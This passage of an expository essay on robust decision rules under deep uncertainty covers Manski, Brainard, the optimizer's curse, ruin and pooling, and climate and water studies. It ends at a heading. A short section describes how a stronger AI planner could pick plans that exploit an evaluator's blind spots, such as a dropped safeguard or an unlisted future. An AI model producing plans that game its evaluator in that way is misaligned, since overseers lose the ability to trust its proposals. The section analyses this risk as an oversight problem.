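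The first year's fraction is (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0), or 32.5%. A year later, 90% of the students in the programme have completed their first grade, so Manski sets the lower bound at 0.9 and the upper bound at 3.9, which raises the fraction to 1.2/3, or 40%. Completion rates in the next three years are 80%, 70% and 70%. The district raises the fraction to 50%, then 70%, and finally 100%, when it knows that the programme's average is 3.1. The average for a whole cohort rises from 2.83 in the first cohort to 3.10 in the last.

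A district that used maximin would compare 2.7 with a worst case of 0 and enrol nobody. It would have no results from the programme, so a year later its bounds would still be 0 and 4. It would make the same decision every year, and each cohort would complete 0.4 fewer grades than it could have.

In Manski's illustration the programme succeeds. Suppose instead that it fails, with completion rates of 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, for an average of 1.8 grades. The fraction assigned to the programme goes from 32.5% to 30%, then to 20%, and then to zero in the fourth year, because by then the upper bound on the programme's average is 2.5 grades, below the status quo's 2.7. The first three cohorts lose averages of about 0.29, 0.27 and 0.18 grades. Deferring to the status quo would have avoided these losses. In the successful case, the later cohorts each gain an average of 0.4 grades for as long as the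 programme runs.

The method works best when results arrive quickly and a bad policy is easy to withdraw. If the harm appears only after decades, the planner will have raised the fraction based on early results that provide little evidence of that harm. Manski similarly criticizes ordinary trials, which are often too short to observe the outcomes that matter and measure substitutes such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Under his scheme, the planner tracks the real outcome for as long as necessary.

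### How strongly to respond

For many policies the question is how much to do. A central bank that expects inflation to miss its target has to decide how far to move interest rates. The small-change version of the charge is that uncertainty makes the bank move them too little. The usual justification for a smaller response comes from the economist William Brainard's 1967 model, which *Policymaking under uncertainty* (Barlevy, 2009) explains and extends.

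In the model, some variable will miss its target by x unless the policymaker acts. Each unit of action r reduces the miss by k on average, but the true effect is uncertain, with variance σ². The loss is the square of whatever miss remains. Apart from a constant for outside disturbances, the expected loss is:

(x − kr)² + σ²r²

The first term is the miss that the policymaker expects to remain, and it falls to zero at r = x/k. The second is the uncertainty that the action itself creates, which grows with the size of the action. The two are in balance at:

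r = x / (k + σ²/k)

With x = 10, k = 1 and σ = 0.5, the best response is 8, while a policymaker who was certain of the effect would choose 10. A response of 10 closes the gap on average but creates a lot of variation, so its expected loss is 25. A response of 8 has an expected loss of 20, and doing nothing has a loss of 100. If σ rises to 2, the best response falls to 2. Uncertainty about outside disturbances leaves the best response unchanged, since no action changes their size.

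Brainard's policymaker minimises an average loss with known probabilities, so expected value, and not just robustness screening, can favour smaller changes. This caution comes from penalising the spread of outcomes, which the port example does by subtracting one standard deviation from the mean and Brainard's model does through its squared loss.

Barlevy then removes the probabilities. The policymaker knows only a range for the effect and minimises the largest possible loss. If the range includes both positive and negative effects, the policymaker does nothing, because any action might make the miss larger. If the whole range is positive, the response is x divided by the midpoint of the range. With a range from 0.5 to 1.5, the response is 10, which is the same as under certainty and larger than Brainard's response, which minimises the average loss. If the best estimate is still 1 but the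 range runs from 0.2 to 1.2, the response is about 14.

The change from action to inaction is abrupt. With effects between 0.1 and 2.1, the response is about 9, but it falls to zero if the lower end moves to −0.1. Barlevy considers this an unattractive feature of the worst-case approach, since a tiny advantage in one scenario determines the whole policy, as in the earthquake example.

### Why some robust policies are aggressive

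Economists call this worst-case approach robust control, after the engineering methods it draws on. Early applications to monetary policy, including Thomas Sargent's in 1999 and Marc Giannoni's in 2002, recommended stronger action under uncertainty. Barlevy attributes Sargent's and Giannoni's results to the kinds of uncertainty they studied.

Sargent's central bank does not know how long shocks last. In Barlevy's simplified version, a fraction ρ of each period's shock carries over into the next, and the bank responds to the previous shock by a fixed proportion a. If the bank knew ρ, it would set a equal to ρ. If it knows only that ρ is between 0.5 and 0.9, the robust policy is to respond more strongly than the midpoint of 0.7, because a long-lasting shock that the bank underestimates keeps pushing the economy off target. At a = 0.7, the avoidable loss is about four times as large when ρ is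 0.9 as when it is 0.5. The robust policy sets a at about 0.77, where the two losses are equal.

A bank that minimises its average loss would also respond more strongly. If it thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, its best response is about 0.82, which is above the robust response. According to Barlevy, both approaches can recommend restraint in Brainard's model, because doing nothing shields the policymaker from uncertainty about the policy's effect. Both recommend action in Sargent's model, because doing too little is the worse mistake there.

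The central bank in Giannoni's model is uncertain about the trade-off between inflation and output. In the worst case, bringing inflation back to target requires a large deviation in output, so the robust policy holds output steadier and lets inflation move more. The policy is aggressive on output and relaxed on inflation, so whether it counts as conservative depends on which variable is meant.

Barlevy argues that asymmetries in the problem can matter as much as the criterion, but the criterion still matters. In the example with x = 10, the response is 8, 10 or 0 depending on the criterion and the range. The criterion also matters in Manski's (2012) *Choosing Size of Government Under Ambiguity*, where a planner has seen the results of one level of public spending on infrastructure and knows only that more spending raises wages with diminishing returns. A wide range of spending levels is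 defensible, depending on whether the planner uses expected welfare, maximin, minimax regret or the Hurwicz rule. Manski concludes that a society can rationalise either a small or a large government.

### When other people expect the caution

Brainard's model also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour because they expect the policymaker to be cautious. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020), a Banque de France working paper, drops that assumption. Inflation depends partly on what firms and households expect it to be, and they can foresee that a cautious central bank will only partly offset a shock.

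Suppose that a shock will push inflation one point below target unless the bank cuts interest rates, and that a one-point cut would offset it on average. With the same uncertainty as in Brainard's example, the cautious bank cuts by 0.8 and accepts that inflation will be 0.2 below target. If people expect this, they lower their inflation expectations by 0.2, which reduces inflation further. The bank now faces a shortfall of 1.2 and cuts by 0.96 instead of 0.8, which leaves inflation 0.24 below target, and expectations fall again. The process ends with a one-point cut and inflation 0.25 below target.

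The bank then ends up cutting rates as much as a bank that ignored uncertainty would, and still misses its target. Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias, which applies only to shocks that people foresee. When a shock is a surprise, expectations have no time to adjust, so the bank makes its smaller cut and accepts the smaller miss, as Brainard recommends.

The bias arises because the bank decides afresh each time and takes expectations as given. A bank that could commit in advance would respond fully to foreseen shocks and cautiously to surprises, and inflation would stay on target after foreseen shocks. Dupraz and colleagues show that when the bank cannot commit, society does better with a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, unless every shock is a surprise.

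## Arguments that the filter protects and arguments that it wastes

The theorems show when a cautious rule keeps the status quo, but not whether it should. One statistical argument that it should is that the plan with the highest estimated value usually turns out to be worth less than its estimate. When an ambitious plan ranks high, an error is especially likely to be the reason, because its benefits are hard to estimate.

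### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the plan with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, even when every estimate is right on average. This is because a plan is more likely to come out highest if its error was upward. Suppose that every plan is truly worth nothing and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook calculation in which the highest of three estimates averages about 0.85 and the highest of thirty about 2. For 1,000 plans the figure is about 3.2.

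The proof is short. Let k be the plan with the highest estimate and m the plan that is truly best, and write v for estimates and μ for true values. Then:

μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₖ − vₘ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The first inequality holds because plan k has the higher estimate, and the second because plan m has the higher true value. The right-hand side is zero on average, because the estimates are right on average. The left-hand side, which is what the chosen plan delivers minus what the analyst expected, therefore cannot be positive on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 essay on Smith and Winkler's result, adds that this average is zero only if the analyst is certain to pick the best plan.

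The effect fades slowly as the plans become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of an error in their simulation raised the original figures. With three plans whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best plan 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen plan's value by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate of value over-optimistic but does not make the decision wrong. If every estimate is equally noisy and the analyst has no other reason to tell the plans apart, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though the analyst should expect less from it than the estimate suggests.

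The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is correctly labeled as holding 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two throws of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label is 60. A person who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

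### Discounting for noise

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. Assume that the true values of plans of a certain type follow a bell curve around zero, where zero means no better than the status quo, and that t is the standard deviation of this curve. Assume also that each estimate v equals the true value μ plus an independent error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The most probable true value, given the estimate, is the one that makes this sum smallest:

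μ²/t² + (v − μ)²/s²

The first term grows as μ moves away from zero, and the second grows as μ moves away from the estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives μ/t² = (v − μ)/s², and therefore:

μ = v × t²/(t² + s²)

The most probable value of a bell curve is also its average, so an analyst who uses this formula will not be disappointed on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that choosing by the corrected values does at least as well, on average, as choosing by the raw ones.

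Suppose an analyst estimates the overall benefit of an incremental plan at 12 million pounds, with noise of 5 million, and that of an ambitious plan at 100 million, with noise of 30 million.

| Plan | Estimate | Noise (s) | Spread of true values (t) | Multiplier | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 12 | 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 9.6 |
| Ambitious | 100 | 30 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Ambitious, with more varied true values | 100 | 30 | 40 | 0.64 | 64 |

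If plans of both types rarely differ from the status quo by much more than 10 million, the ambitious plan's lead shrinks from 88 million to 0.4 million. Raising the noise in the ambitious plan's estimate from 30 million to 31 million would then put the incremental plan ahead. But if ambitious plans vary a lot in value, with t at 40, the ambitious plan is worth more than six times as much as the incremental one.

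The correction therefore depends heavily on t, which nobody observes directly, but the estimates give some evidence about it. Across many plans, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), which is about 32 when t is 10 and 50 when t is 40. About one ambitious plan in 1,300 would get an estimate of 100 or more if t were 10, and about one in 44 if t were 40. An AI planner that wrote 1,000 ambitious plans would probably produce one or two such estimates even if t were only 10, and the plans behind them would be worth about 10 each. Twenty such estimates would be evidence that t was larger, provided that the figure for the noise was right.

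The formula discounts a plan for the noise in its estimate, not for the spread of its outcomes. Consider a lottery that pays 200 million or nothing on the toss of a fair coin. Everyone knows that its average is 100 million, so s is zero and the formula doesn't discount it. Now consider a drug that would have the same effect in every future, but that researchers have measured in only one tiny trial. The formula cuts its estimate severely. The mean minus one standard deviation would instead reduce the lottery to zero and leave the drug's estimate unchanged. In the port example, it subtracted 53.5 million from the terminal's mean because its payoffs varied across futures, and it would have subtracted the same amount if the analyst had known every payoff exactly.

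Defenders of robustness screening can reply that spread is often the best available clue to noise, because a plan whose outcome depends strongly on which future arrives is usually also hard to value. They can add that people facing deep uncertainty do not know t or s, so a robust rule might roughly substitute for a correction they cannot calculate. The correction does depend on accurate assumptions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the correction's guarantee fails if the assumed distribution of true values differs from the real one, and that some bias remains if the assumed distribution is too wide. Correcting too much is also a problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports that shrinking estimates towards zero becomes too aggressive as true effects grow, while the unadjusted estimates improve. The best correction also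 depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats valuing the selected option accurately and keeping regret about the selection low as separate objectives.

Even a rough substitute has to discount roughly the right plans. A loss floor ignores noise in the estimated gains, so it would pass a plan with wildly exaggerated gains as long as its claimed losses were small. The optimizer's curse supports scepticism about large estimated benefits that rest on little evidence. The record of over-optimistic projects is relevant to how strong that scepticism should be.

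### Losses with no recovery

A second argument for the filter is that it protects against losses that cannot be undone. Suppose a society expects its present arrangements to yield 1,000 units of benefit over the next 500 years. A new plan has a 90% chance of adding 100 units immediately and a 10% chance of destroying everything. The plan's expected gain is 90 units, but its expected loss is 100, because the society would lose the 1,000 units still to come if the plan failed. The society should therefore reject the plan, though an analyst who counted only the plan's own gains would favor it.

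Repetition makes this worse. A society that accepted one such plan every decade would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten decades. Losses short of ruin can also accumulate if people stake everything each time. If a bet is equally likely to raise a person's wealth by 80% or cut it by 60%, the average gain is 10% a round, and the average result after ten rounds is about 2.6 times the starting wealth. But someone who wins five rounds and loses five ends with about a fifth of their starting wealth, because a win followed by a loss leaves 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72 of the stake. A few very lucky players account for the high average.

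The first example uses ordinary expected-value calculations that include later gains. These calculations are a reason to count the losses from ruin, but not to reject a plan that might lose a town 30 million pounds that it could earn back. A council that rejects every plan with a possible loss above 5 million pounds may have a sensible budget rule, but it cannot defend that rule by pointing to extinction or collapse.

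Mogensen and Thorstad give another reason for defining catastrophe by a fixed level instead of by regret. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, yet people would still call the outcome a catastrophe. The outcome would fall below a fixed level, which does not depend on the other options.

The strongest reply is that present policy can also end in ruin. Suppose the status quo has a 2% risk of collapse each decade. The chance of lasting fifty decades is then about 36%. A reform with a one-off 10% risk of collapse that cuts the later risk to 0.5% a decade raises that chance to about 70%. A screen that checks only new plans for irreversible harm would reject this reform and keep the more dangerous policy.

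### When the planner is stronger than the evaluator

The optimizer's curse assumes that errors are random. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans will also find plans whose flaws the evaluator misses, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, and ten of them save money by dropping a safeguard that the evaluator's model leaves out. Picking a plan at random would give a 1% chance of getting one of the ten. But because the model includes the savings and not the danger, those ten may have the highest scores, and then anyone who picks the top plan will get one of them. The formula for shrinking estimates does not help here, because it assumes that the size of the error is unrelated to the plan's true value.

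The same problem occurs on a small scale in machine learning. In Q-learning, a method for training agents by trial and error, a program estimates how valuable each action is and updates that estimate using the highest estimate for the next step. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that the updated estimates are too high because the program uses the same estimates to choose the action and to value it. Hado van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates based on different data and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it. In his experiments, this version learned faster.

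Evaluators could choose a plan using one set of futures and judge it on another. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the second score is right on average. But two evaluators that share a model of the world, or learned from the same data, may make the same errors. A planner that has seen the second set can also exploit its errors.

This argument partly justifies a preference for small changes. People have watched the status quo operate, so they can predict the effects of a similar plan more from observation than from a model, which leaves the planner fewer errors to exploit. This is a serious advantage when the evaluator cannot follow the planner's reasoning. However, a plan's size is a poor measure of how well people understand it. Adjusting one setting in an electricity grid's control software is a tiny change that may hide a fatal flaw, whereas a long sea wall is an enormous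 project that engineers can check. Robustness screening also depends on the evaluator's list of futures. A strong planner could find a plan that does well in every listed future but fails in one that nobody thought to list, and the screen would give it a high score.

### Screening projects one at a time

Opponents of robustness screening can point to projects it rejects despite a positive average return. For example, a project with a 30% chance of gaining 100 and a 70% chance of losing 30 gains 9 on average, but maximin and any strict loss floor reject it.

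Now suppose that a government has twenty such projects with independent results. Its total return is 130 for each success, minus 600. The expected gain is 180, but the government loses money if four or fewer projects succeed, which happens about 24% of the time. With a hundred projects, the chance of an overall loss falls to about 8%. A reviewer who rejects each project individually as too risky therefore gives up an expected gain of 180 on the twenty projects to avoid a risk that mostly disappears when the government pools them.

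Maximin rejects the twenty projects even when the analyst presents them as a single plan, because in the worst case all of them fail, with a loss of 600. That would happen only about once in 1,250 times. A satisficing rule does better if the analyst applies the threshold to the whole plan, since the plan breaks even or better in 76% of cases.

Pooling works only if some projects can succeed when others fail. If all twenty projects depend on the same trade boom, the government either gains 2,000 or loses 600, and its chance of a loss is 70%, the same as with one project. A single plan for a whole society, such as a new constitution or a change to the global climate, has no other projects to offset its losses. Plans from one AI planner may also be less independent than they seem, because an error in the planner's picture of the world could affect them all.

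A society that makes many large decisions one at a time could still pool their risks over the years, but only if the failures are independent and leave it able to try again. The pooling argument is therefore weakest for plans to which the irreversibility argument applies. For a research agency or an investment fund with many modest bets, pooling is a strong objection to screening each proposal separately.

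### The reversal test

People may also reject a plan because they are used to what they have. *The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a check for this bias in debates about technologies for enhancing human abilities. If someone thinks that raising a quantity would be bad, the check is to ask whether lowering it would also be bad. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad believes that the present level is at or near the best one, and should explain why. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord say, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

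The test also applies easily to policies that can be scaled up or down. If reviewers reject a plan to double a city's bus service and would also reject a plan to halve it, they should be able to explain why the present timetable is close to ideal. A rule can fail the test without any human prejudice. Under the maximin theorem, it can keep the present level in both cases when the status quo is well understood and a change in either direction might backfire.

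Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer the status quo. Planners may have adjusted the timetable for decades, or evolution may have adjusted a biological trait, and changing either may have drawbacks of its own. Bostrom and Ord designed a second version of their test partly to deal with the drawbacks of change. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that people prevent this with a treatment that permanently raises it by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless people reverse the treatment. Anyone who would not reverse it seems to accept that the higher level is better, and the drawbacks of change no longer explain their opposition to raising intelligence in the first place.

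The test has limits as an audit of ambitious plans. Building a deep-water terminal or changing twenty things at once has no obvious opposite. Reviewers may also reject both a change and its opposite because each carries a real risk of disaster. The test requires them to explain why they rejected both, but an explanation based on risk may be sound.

### Waiting and keeping options open

Rejecting or postponing a plan can also cause harm that its reviewers never see. Manski's cautious school district lost 0.4 grades per student every year it held back a summer programme that worked. People harmed by a bad policy can usually identify the cause, but those who would have gained from a rejected one often do not know it existed.

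Delay can still be worthwhile if it brings information. Suppose a bridge has an even chance of gaining 100 million pounds or losing 60 million, so building it now has an expected value of 20 million. A year-long traffic study would reveal whether the bridge would gain or lose money, but the delay would reduce any gain by 10 million. A city that waits for the study builds only if the bridge would gain money, so it expects half of 90 million, or 45 million. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the gain by less than 60 million. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting and then building anyway has an expected value of 15 million, which is less than building now.

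This reasoning supports a more general doctrine, normative incrementalism, which advises decision-makers to prefer choices that keep options open because the future is so uncertain. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, developed a version of it from a dilemma he described in 1980. When a technology is new, society could easily control it but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is evident, control has become expensive and slow.

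*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that Collingridge wanted more than watching for errors. He wanted decisions that people could correct, technologies that still work tolerably when the assumptions behind them prove wrong, and a range of alternatives so that society does not rely on any one. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Small units combine the benefits of pooling with those of reversibility, since each can fail without bringing down the rest.

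Genus and Stirling argue that European Union policy tends to treat innovation as good in itself, whatever alternatives it closes off. They say it often starts with technologies that powerful interests already favour and then looks for problems to solve with them. An ambitious plan may therefore strengthen the existing order rather than challenge it, and a screen that demands flexibility may work against those interests.

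Incrementalism faces several objections. Keeping options open means forgoing the benefits of acting, and a city that never built on any of its land would have no housing. Some plans, such as the port terminal, have no useful small version. Small steps can also lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen. Each new house on a flood plain is a minor decision, but after a thousand of them the town can no longer let the river flood. The method also depends on officials looking for mistakes and admitting them, which they may have little incentive to do.

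Sometimes the larger plan is also the more flexible one. A port that can take vessels of any size leaves a town with more choices than an ageing quay does. An evaluator who wants to protect flexibility should compare the options that each plan and the status quo would open and close, instead of judging flexibility by a plan's size.

### Can a robust rule do without probabilities?

Most of these arguments rely on probabilities, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether robust satisficing, the rule of choosing the plan that meets a threshold in the most futures, can be justified without probabilities. If it can, defending it would not require the optimizer's curse or calculations about ruin.

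Their worry that counting futures brings probabilities back in rests on simple arithmetic. If a plan has a payoff of 1 in every future where it passes and 0 in every future where it fails, and all futures are equally probable, its expected value is the share of futures it passes. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this equivalence in 1972 in an influential paper on robustness in operations research.

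Analysts can instead count how many of the probability assignments that fit the evidence give a plan an acceptable expected value. But this method faces a similar objection, due to Savage. Suppose an official gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the chance of severe climate damage is 10% and that it is 30%. Averaging the two chances gives 20%, so she has a single probability for severe damage even though she claimed that the evidence did not support one.

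Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the averaging makes sense only if exactly one of the assignments is correct and the official does not know which. Some philosophers, such as James Joyce, hold that when evidence is incomplete, the right response is a range of probabilities with no single correct value in it. On that view, the size of a region within the range is not the probability of anything.

Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this reply will persuade, because writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct value exists. The reply also fails for the more common practice of counting futures, because exactly one future will happen. For that practice, they find the charge of covertly assuming probabilities harder to answer.

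Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust rule should look for plans that are good enough in many cases rather than plans that are best in many cases, as Martin Starr's 1966 rule does. They answer with an analogy in which each probability assignment is a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite plan. Suppose 60% favour carbon taxes with subsidies and 40% favour taxes alone. If someone divides the combined policy into two versions, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters may split 30 to 30, and taxes alone will win. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every plan that meets the threshold. Most voters who approve one combined version will approve the other, so dividing the policy makes little difference.

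This protection matters because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like. It holds only if the threshold is fixed in advance, for example as a minimum income per person. The RAND analysts usually define "good enough" by regret, so a new option can change which plans pass, as the housing scheme changed the result for the port. Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision-makers do not want their choices to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding the spoiler effect.

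A fixed threshold doesn't have to make the rule conservative, as the port example showed. Mogensen and Thorstad also suggest that a good choice must meet the threshold, but that other grounds can be used to choose among the plans that do. An evaluator could then check for unacceptable results first and credit large gains afterward.

Mogensen and Thorstad concede that the voting analogy only shows satisficing to be better than Starr's rule. Other voting methods need no threshold and might be better still. They cannot appeal to experience either. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the claim that their method improves decisions needs empirical testing, but the policies it is meant for take decades or longer to play out. The existing evaluations that Mogensen and Thorstad mention examine how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them.

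## What robustness analyses recommended in climate, water and flood planning

The closest evidence to a track record for robust plans comes from modelling studies in which researchers apply several criteria to one planning problem. If robustness screening is conservative, cautious criteria should lead to plans closer to current policy than expected value does. In climate policy, guarding against a wrong model instead led to plans further from current policy than expected value did. The water and flood studies are less informative because they mostly report how similarly the criteria rank the options, with little on how far the top-ranked option departs from current practice.

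### How much carbon to emit

*Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni, 2015) treats climate policy as the choice of a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that the world emits between 2010 and 2100. A smaller budget is a more ambitious plan. At 40 billion tonnes a year, which is close to the present rate, emissions would total 3,600 billion tonnes over the ninety years.

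The researchers used evidence that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gathered for its 2013–14 report. They took the cost of cutting emissions from about 750 model runs, the warming from 38 climate models and the economic damage from 20 published estimates. Because experts disagree at each step, they used two types of cost model, two types of ocean model and three damage curves, which gave twelve combinations, each with its own probability distribution for future consumption.

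They then selected a budget using three rules. Standard expected utility is the probability-weighted average of how much people value their consumption, with all twelve combinations weighted equally. Maxmin expected utility ranks budgets by their lowest expected utility under any combination, so it uses the probabilities within each combination but assigns none to the combinations themselves. Maximin ranks budgets by the lowest consumption in any future under any combination.

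Expected utility seems never to select a carbon budget that would hold warming to 2 °C. Maxmin expected utility selected significantly smaller budgets, and only the cautious rules were compatible with the 2 °C target, and only under some assumptions. Changing the decision rule alone moved the budget by 500 billion to almost 2,000 billion tonnes, or 0.25 to 1 °C of warming. That is as large as the effect of changing how heavily the planner discounts the future, the issue climate economists have argued about most.

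The cautious rule was more ambitious because the models disagree most about large emissions budgets. Under a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, the three damage curves give similar results, and the main uncertainty is the cost of cutting emissions. Under a budget of 5,000 billion tonnes, both the average outcome and the worst ones depend heavily on the damage curve. A planner who fears having the wrong model therefore favors smaller budgets.

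The same results give some support to the small-change claim. Maximin never selected a lenient budget, but it also avoided very strict ones. Risk aversion, meaning a stronger dislike of variable outcomes, also favoured moderate budgets. It made the planner stricter when the budget was large, to avoid climate damage, and more lenient when the budget was small, to avoid the risk of very expensive emissions cuts. Drouet and colleagues found this effect relatively modest.

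*A Simple Framework for Climate-Change Policy under Model Uncertainty* (Athanasoglou, Bosetti and Drouet, 2017) applied a form of satisficing to the same distributions. It rated each budget by how likely it was to meet goals at a particular future date, allowing for disagreement among the models. Budgets of 2,000 to 3,000 billion tonnes, in line with about 3 °C of warming, were best at preventing large losses of consumption with high probability. Compared with emitting 40 billion tonnes a year, these budgets would cut total emissions by between a sixth and a little under a half, which is substantial but not nearly enough to meet the 2 °C target.

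Two cautious rules therefore led to different conclusions from the same evidence. One reason may be the fixed date. A rule that checks consumption in a single year counts what a strict policy has cost by then but not the damage it prevents afterwards. Such a rule would favour moderate plans on any problem where costs come early and benefits come late.

### Doing nothing as a candidate

A direct test of the status-quo claim needs inaction on the list of options. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, included it. Their planner wants to minimise the total cost of cutting emissions and of the remaining warming:

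∫₀^∞ ½(αAₜ² + βTₜ²) e^(−δt) dt

Here Aₜ is the quantity of emissions cut in year t, Tₜ is the warming by that year, and α and β set how costly the cuts and the warming are. The discount rate, δ, sets how quickly the weight given to future costs falls. At a rate of 7%, £100 of damage a century from now counts for about 9p today. At 1% it counts for about £37.

DeCanio and colleagues considered a planner who doesn't know how strongly the climate responds to carbon or what discount rate is right, partly because the rate depends on an ethical question about how much future generations matter. They combined six climate models, which give between 1.6 and 2.4 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon, with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, to make 42 futures. They compared 43 policies, made up of the optimal policy for each future plus one that cuts no emissions.

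Minimax regret selected a policy designed for a 2% discount rate, rather than doing nothing, under all nine combinations of α and β tested. The policy was always paired with one of the three most heat-sensitive climate models. Peak warming stayed below 2 °C in seven of the nine cases, even if the most sensitive model was correct. In the other two, where cutting emissions was most expensive, it reached 2.2 and 2.7 °C.

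Inaction fails because it is ruinous in a few futures. In one mid-range case with a 5% discount rate, doing nothing costs 0.79% of the present value of future world output and the best policy costs 0.51%, so the regret is small. At a 1% rate, doing nothing costs 42% and the best policy 3.5%. Minimax regret ranks policies by their largest regret, so the 1% case rules out inaction. A planner who was sure of the 5% rate might see little difference between inaction and the best policy.

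The result depends on some generous assumptions. In the baseline for inaction, emissions grow quickly throughout this century, stay level until 2150 and then decline. This eventually produces 14.7 °C of warming in one of the models, and a lower baseline would make inaction look less bad. The optimal policies also remove more carbon than the world emits during the next century, and DeCanio and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are speculative. The recommended plan is therefore extremely ambitious, but nobody has shown that it is feasible.

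The range of discount rates also matters. If the list had started at 3%, the policy built for 2% would not have been a candidate. DeCanio and colleagues left out a rate of zero because their equations have no solution at that rate.

In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), Manski still recommends minimax regret for climate policy, partly because it avoids what he calls the "extreme conservatism" of maximin. He adds that the costs of cutting emissions, the damage from warming and the baseline are all more uncertain than the 2022 study allowed. The study also measured welfare by world output, which ignores who bears the losses.

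The word "conservative" is ambiguous in this debate. Drouet and colleagues observe that some people treat uncertainty about the climate as a reason to do little, while others treat it as a reason for strict precautions. Both groups are being cautious, the first about the cost of changing the economy and the second about the damage from changing the atmosphere.

### Where the criteria agreed on water and floods

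McPhail and colleagues (2018) applied ten criteria to three planning problems. For every pair of options and every pair of criteria, they checked whether both criteria ranked the same option higher. Two criteria that ranked options independently at random would agree about half the time.

The first problem was the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia, where demand is growing and the climate is getting drier. An optimisation program had already produced 72 packages of desalination plants, rainwater tanks and schemes to collect stormwater. McPhail and colleagues tested the packages in 125 futures and measured the share of years in which supply met demand.

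The second was Lake Como in northern Italy. Its operators store melted snow for farmers downstream, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood the city of Como. The options were 19 rules for releasing water, which an earlier study had optimised for the past climate. The 28 futures were climate projections for the end of the century.

The third problem concerned the Waas, an invented Dutch river that closely resembles part of the Rhine delta. The researchers compared flood damage and deaths under 11 long-term sequences of flood measures in 3,000 possible futures.

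| How often two criteria agreed | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Equal-weight mean and maximin | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and maximin | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Best case only and maximin | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
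| Minimax regret and shortfall from own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

The first row shows that expected value and minimax regret agreed on at least 89% of pairs in every case, which suggests that the choice between them doesn't usually decide a plan's fate. On the Waas, ranking the options by their best future alone usually gave the same result as ranking them by their worst. This happens when some plans are better than others in nearly every future, so the ranking can't be blamed on the choice of criterion. McPhail and colleagues also cite a 2007 comparison by Lempert and Collins, in which expected utility, a precautionary rule and Robust Decision Making gave similar results.

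Maximin was the exception in Adelaide. Many of the 72 packages had a reliability of zero in their worst future, so maximin ranked them as equal, which is the same problem the earthquake caused in the port example. The other criteria could distinguish these packages. Maximin was not choosing smaller packages.

However, two criteria can agree on most pairs of options and still choose different winners. With 19 release rules there are 171 pairs, so 90% agreement leaves about 17 that the criteria rank differently, and the top two rules could be one of those pairs. The options had also been through an optimiser before the comparison, so there were probably few obviously bad ones left for the criteria to disagree about.

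In their analysis of the Waas, McPhail and colleagues left out the cost of the measures because it hardly changed from one future to another. That makes sense in a study of why criteria disagree, but cost is the usual argument for a smaller scheme, so a ranking based on damage and deaths can't show whether a council with a limited budget would have rejected the larger plans.

The 6% in the last row means that two criteria ranked the irrigation options in almost opposite orders. One of them, undesirable deviations, measures how far a plan falls below its own median result in the worse half of futures. McPhail and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the loss of snow degrading some release rules more than others. A basic weakness of undesirable deviations is that it gives an excellent score to a plan that performs badly in every future, because such a plan never falls far below its own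 median.

### A dam that failed consistently

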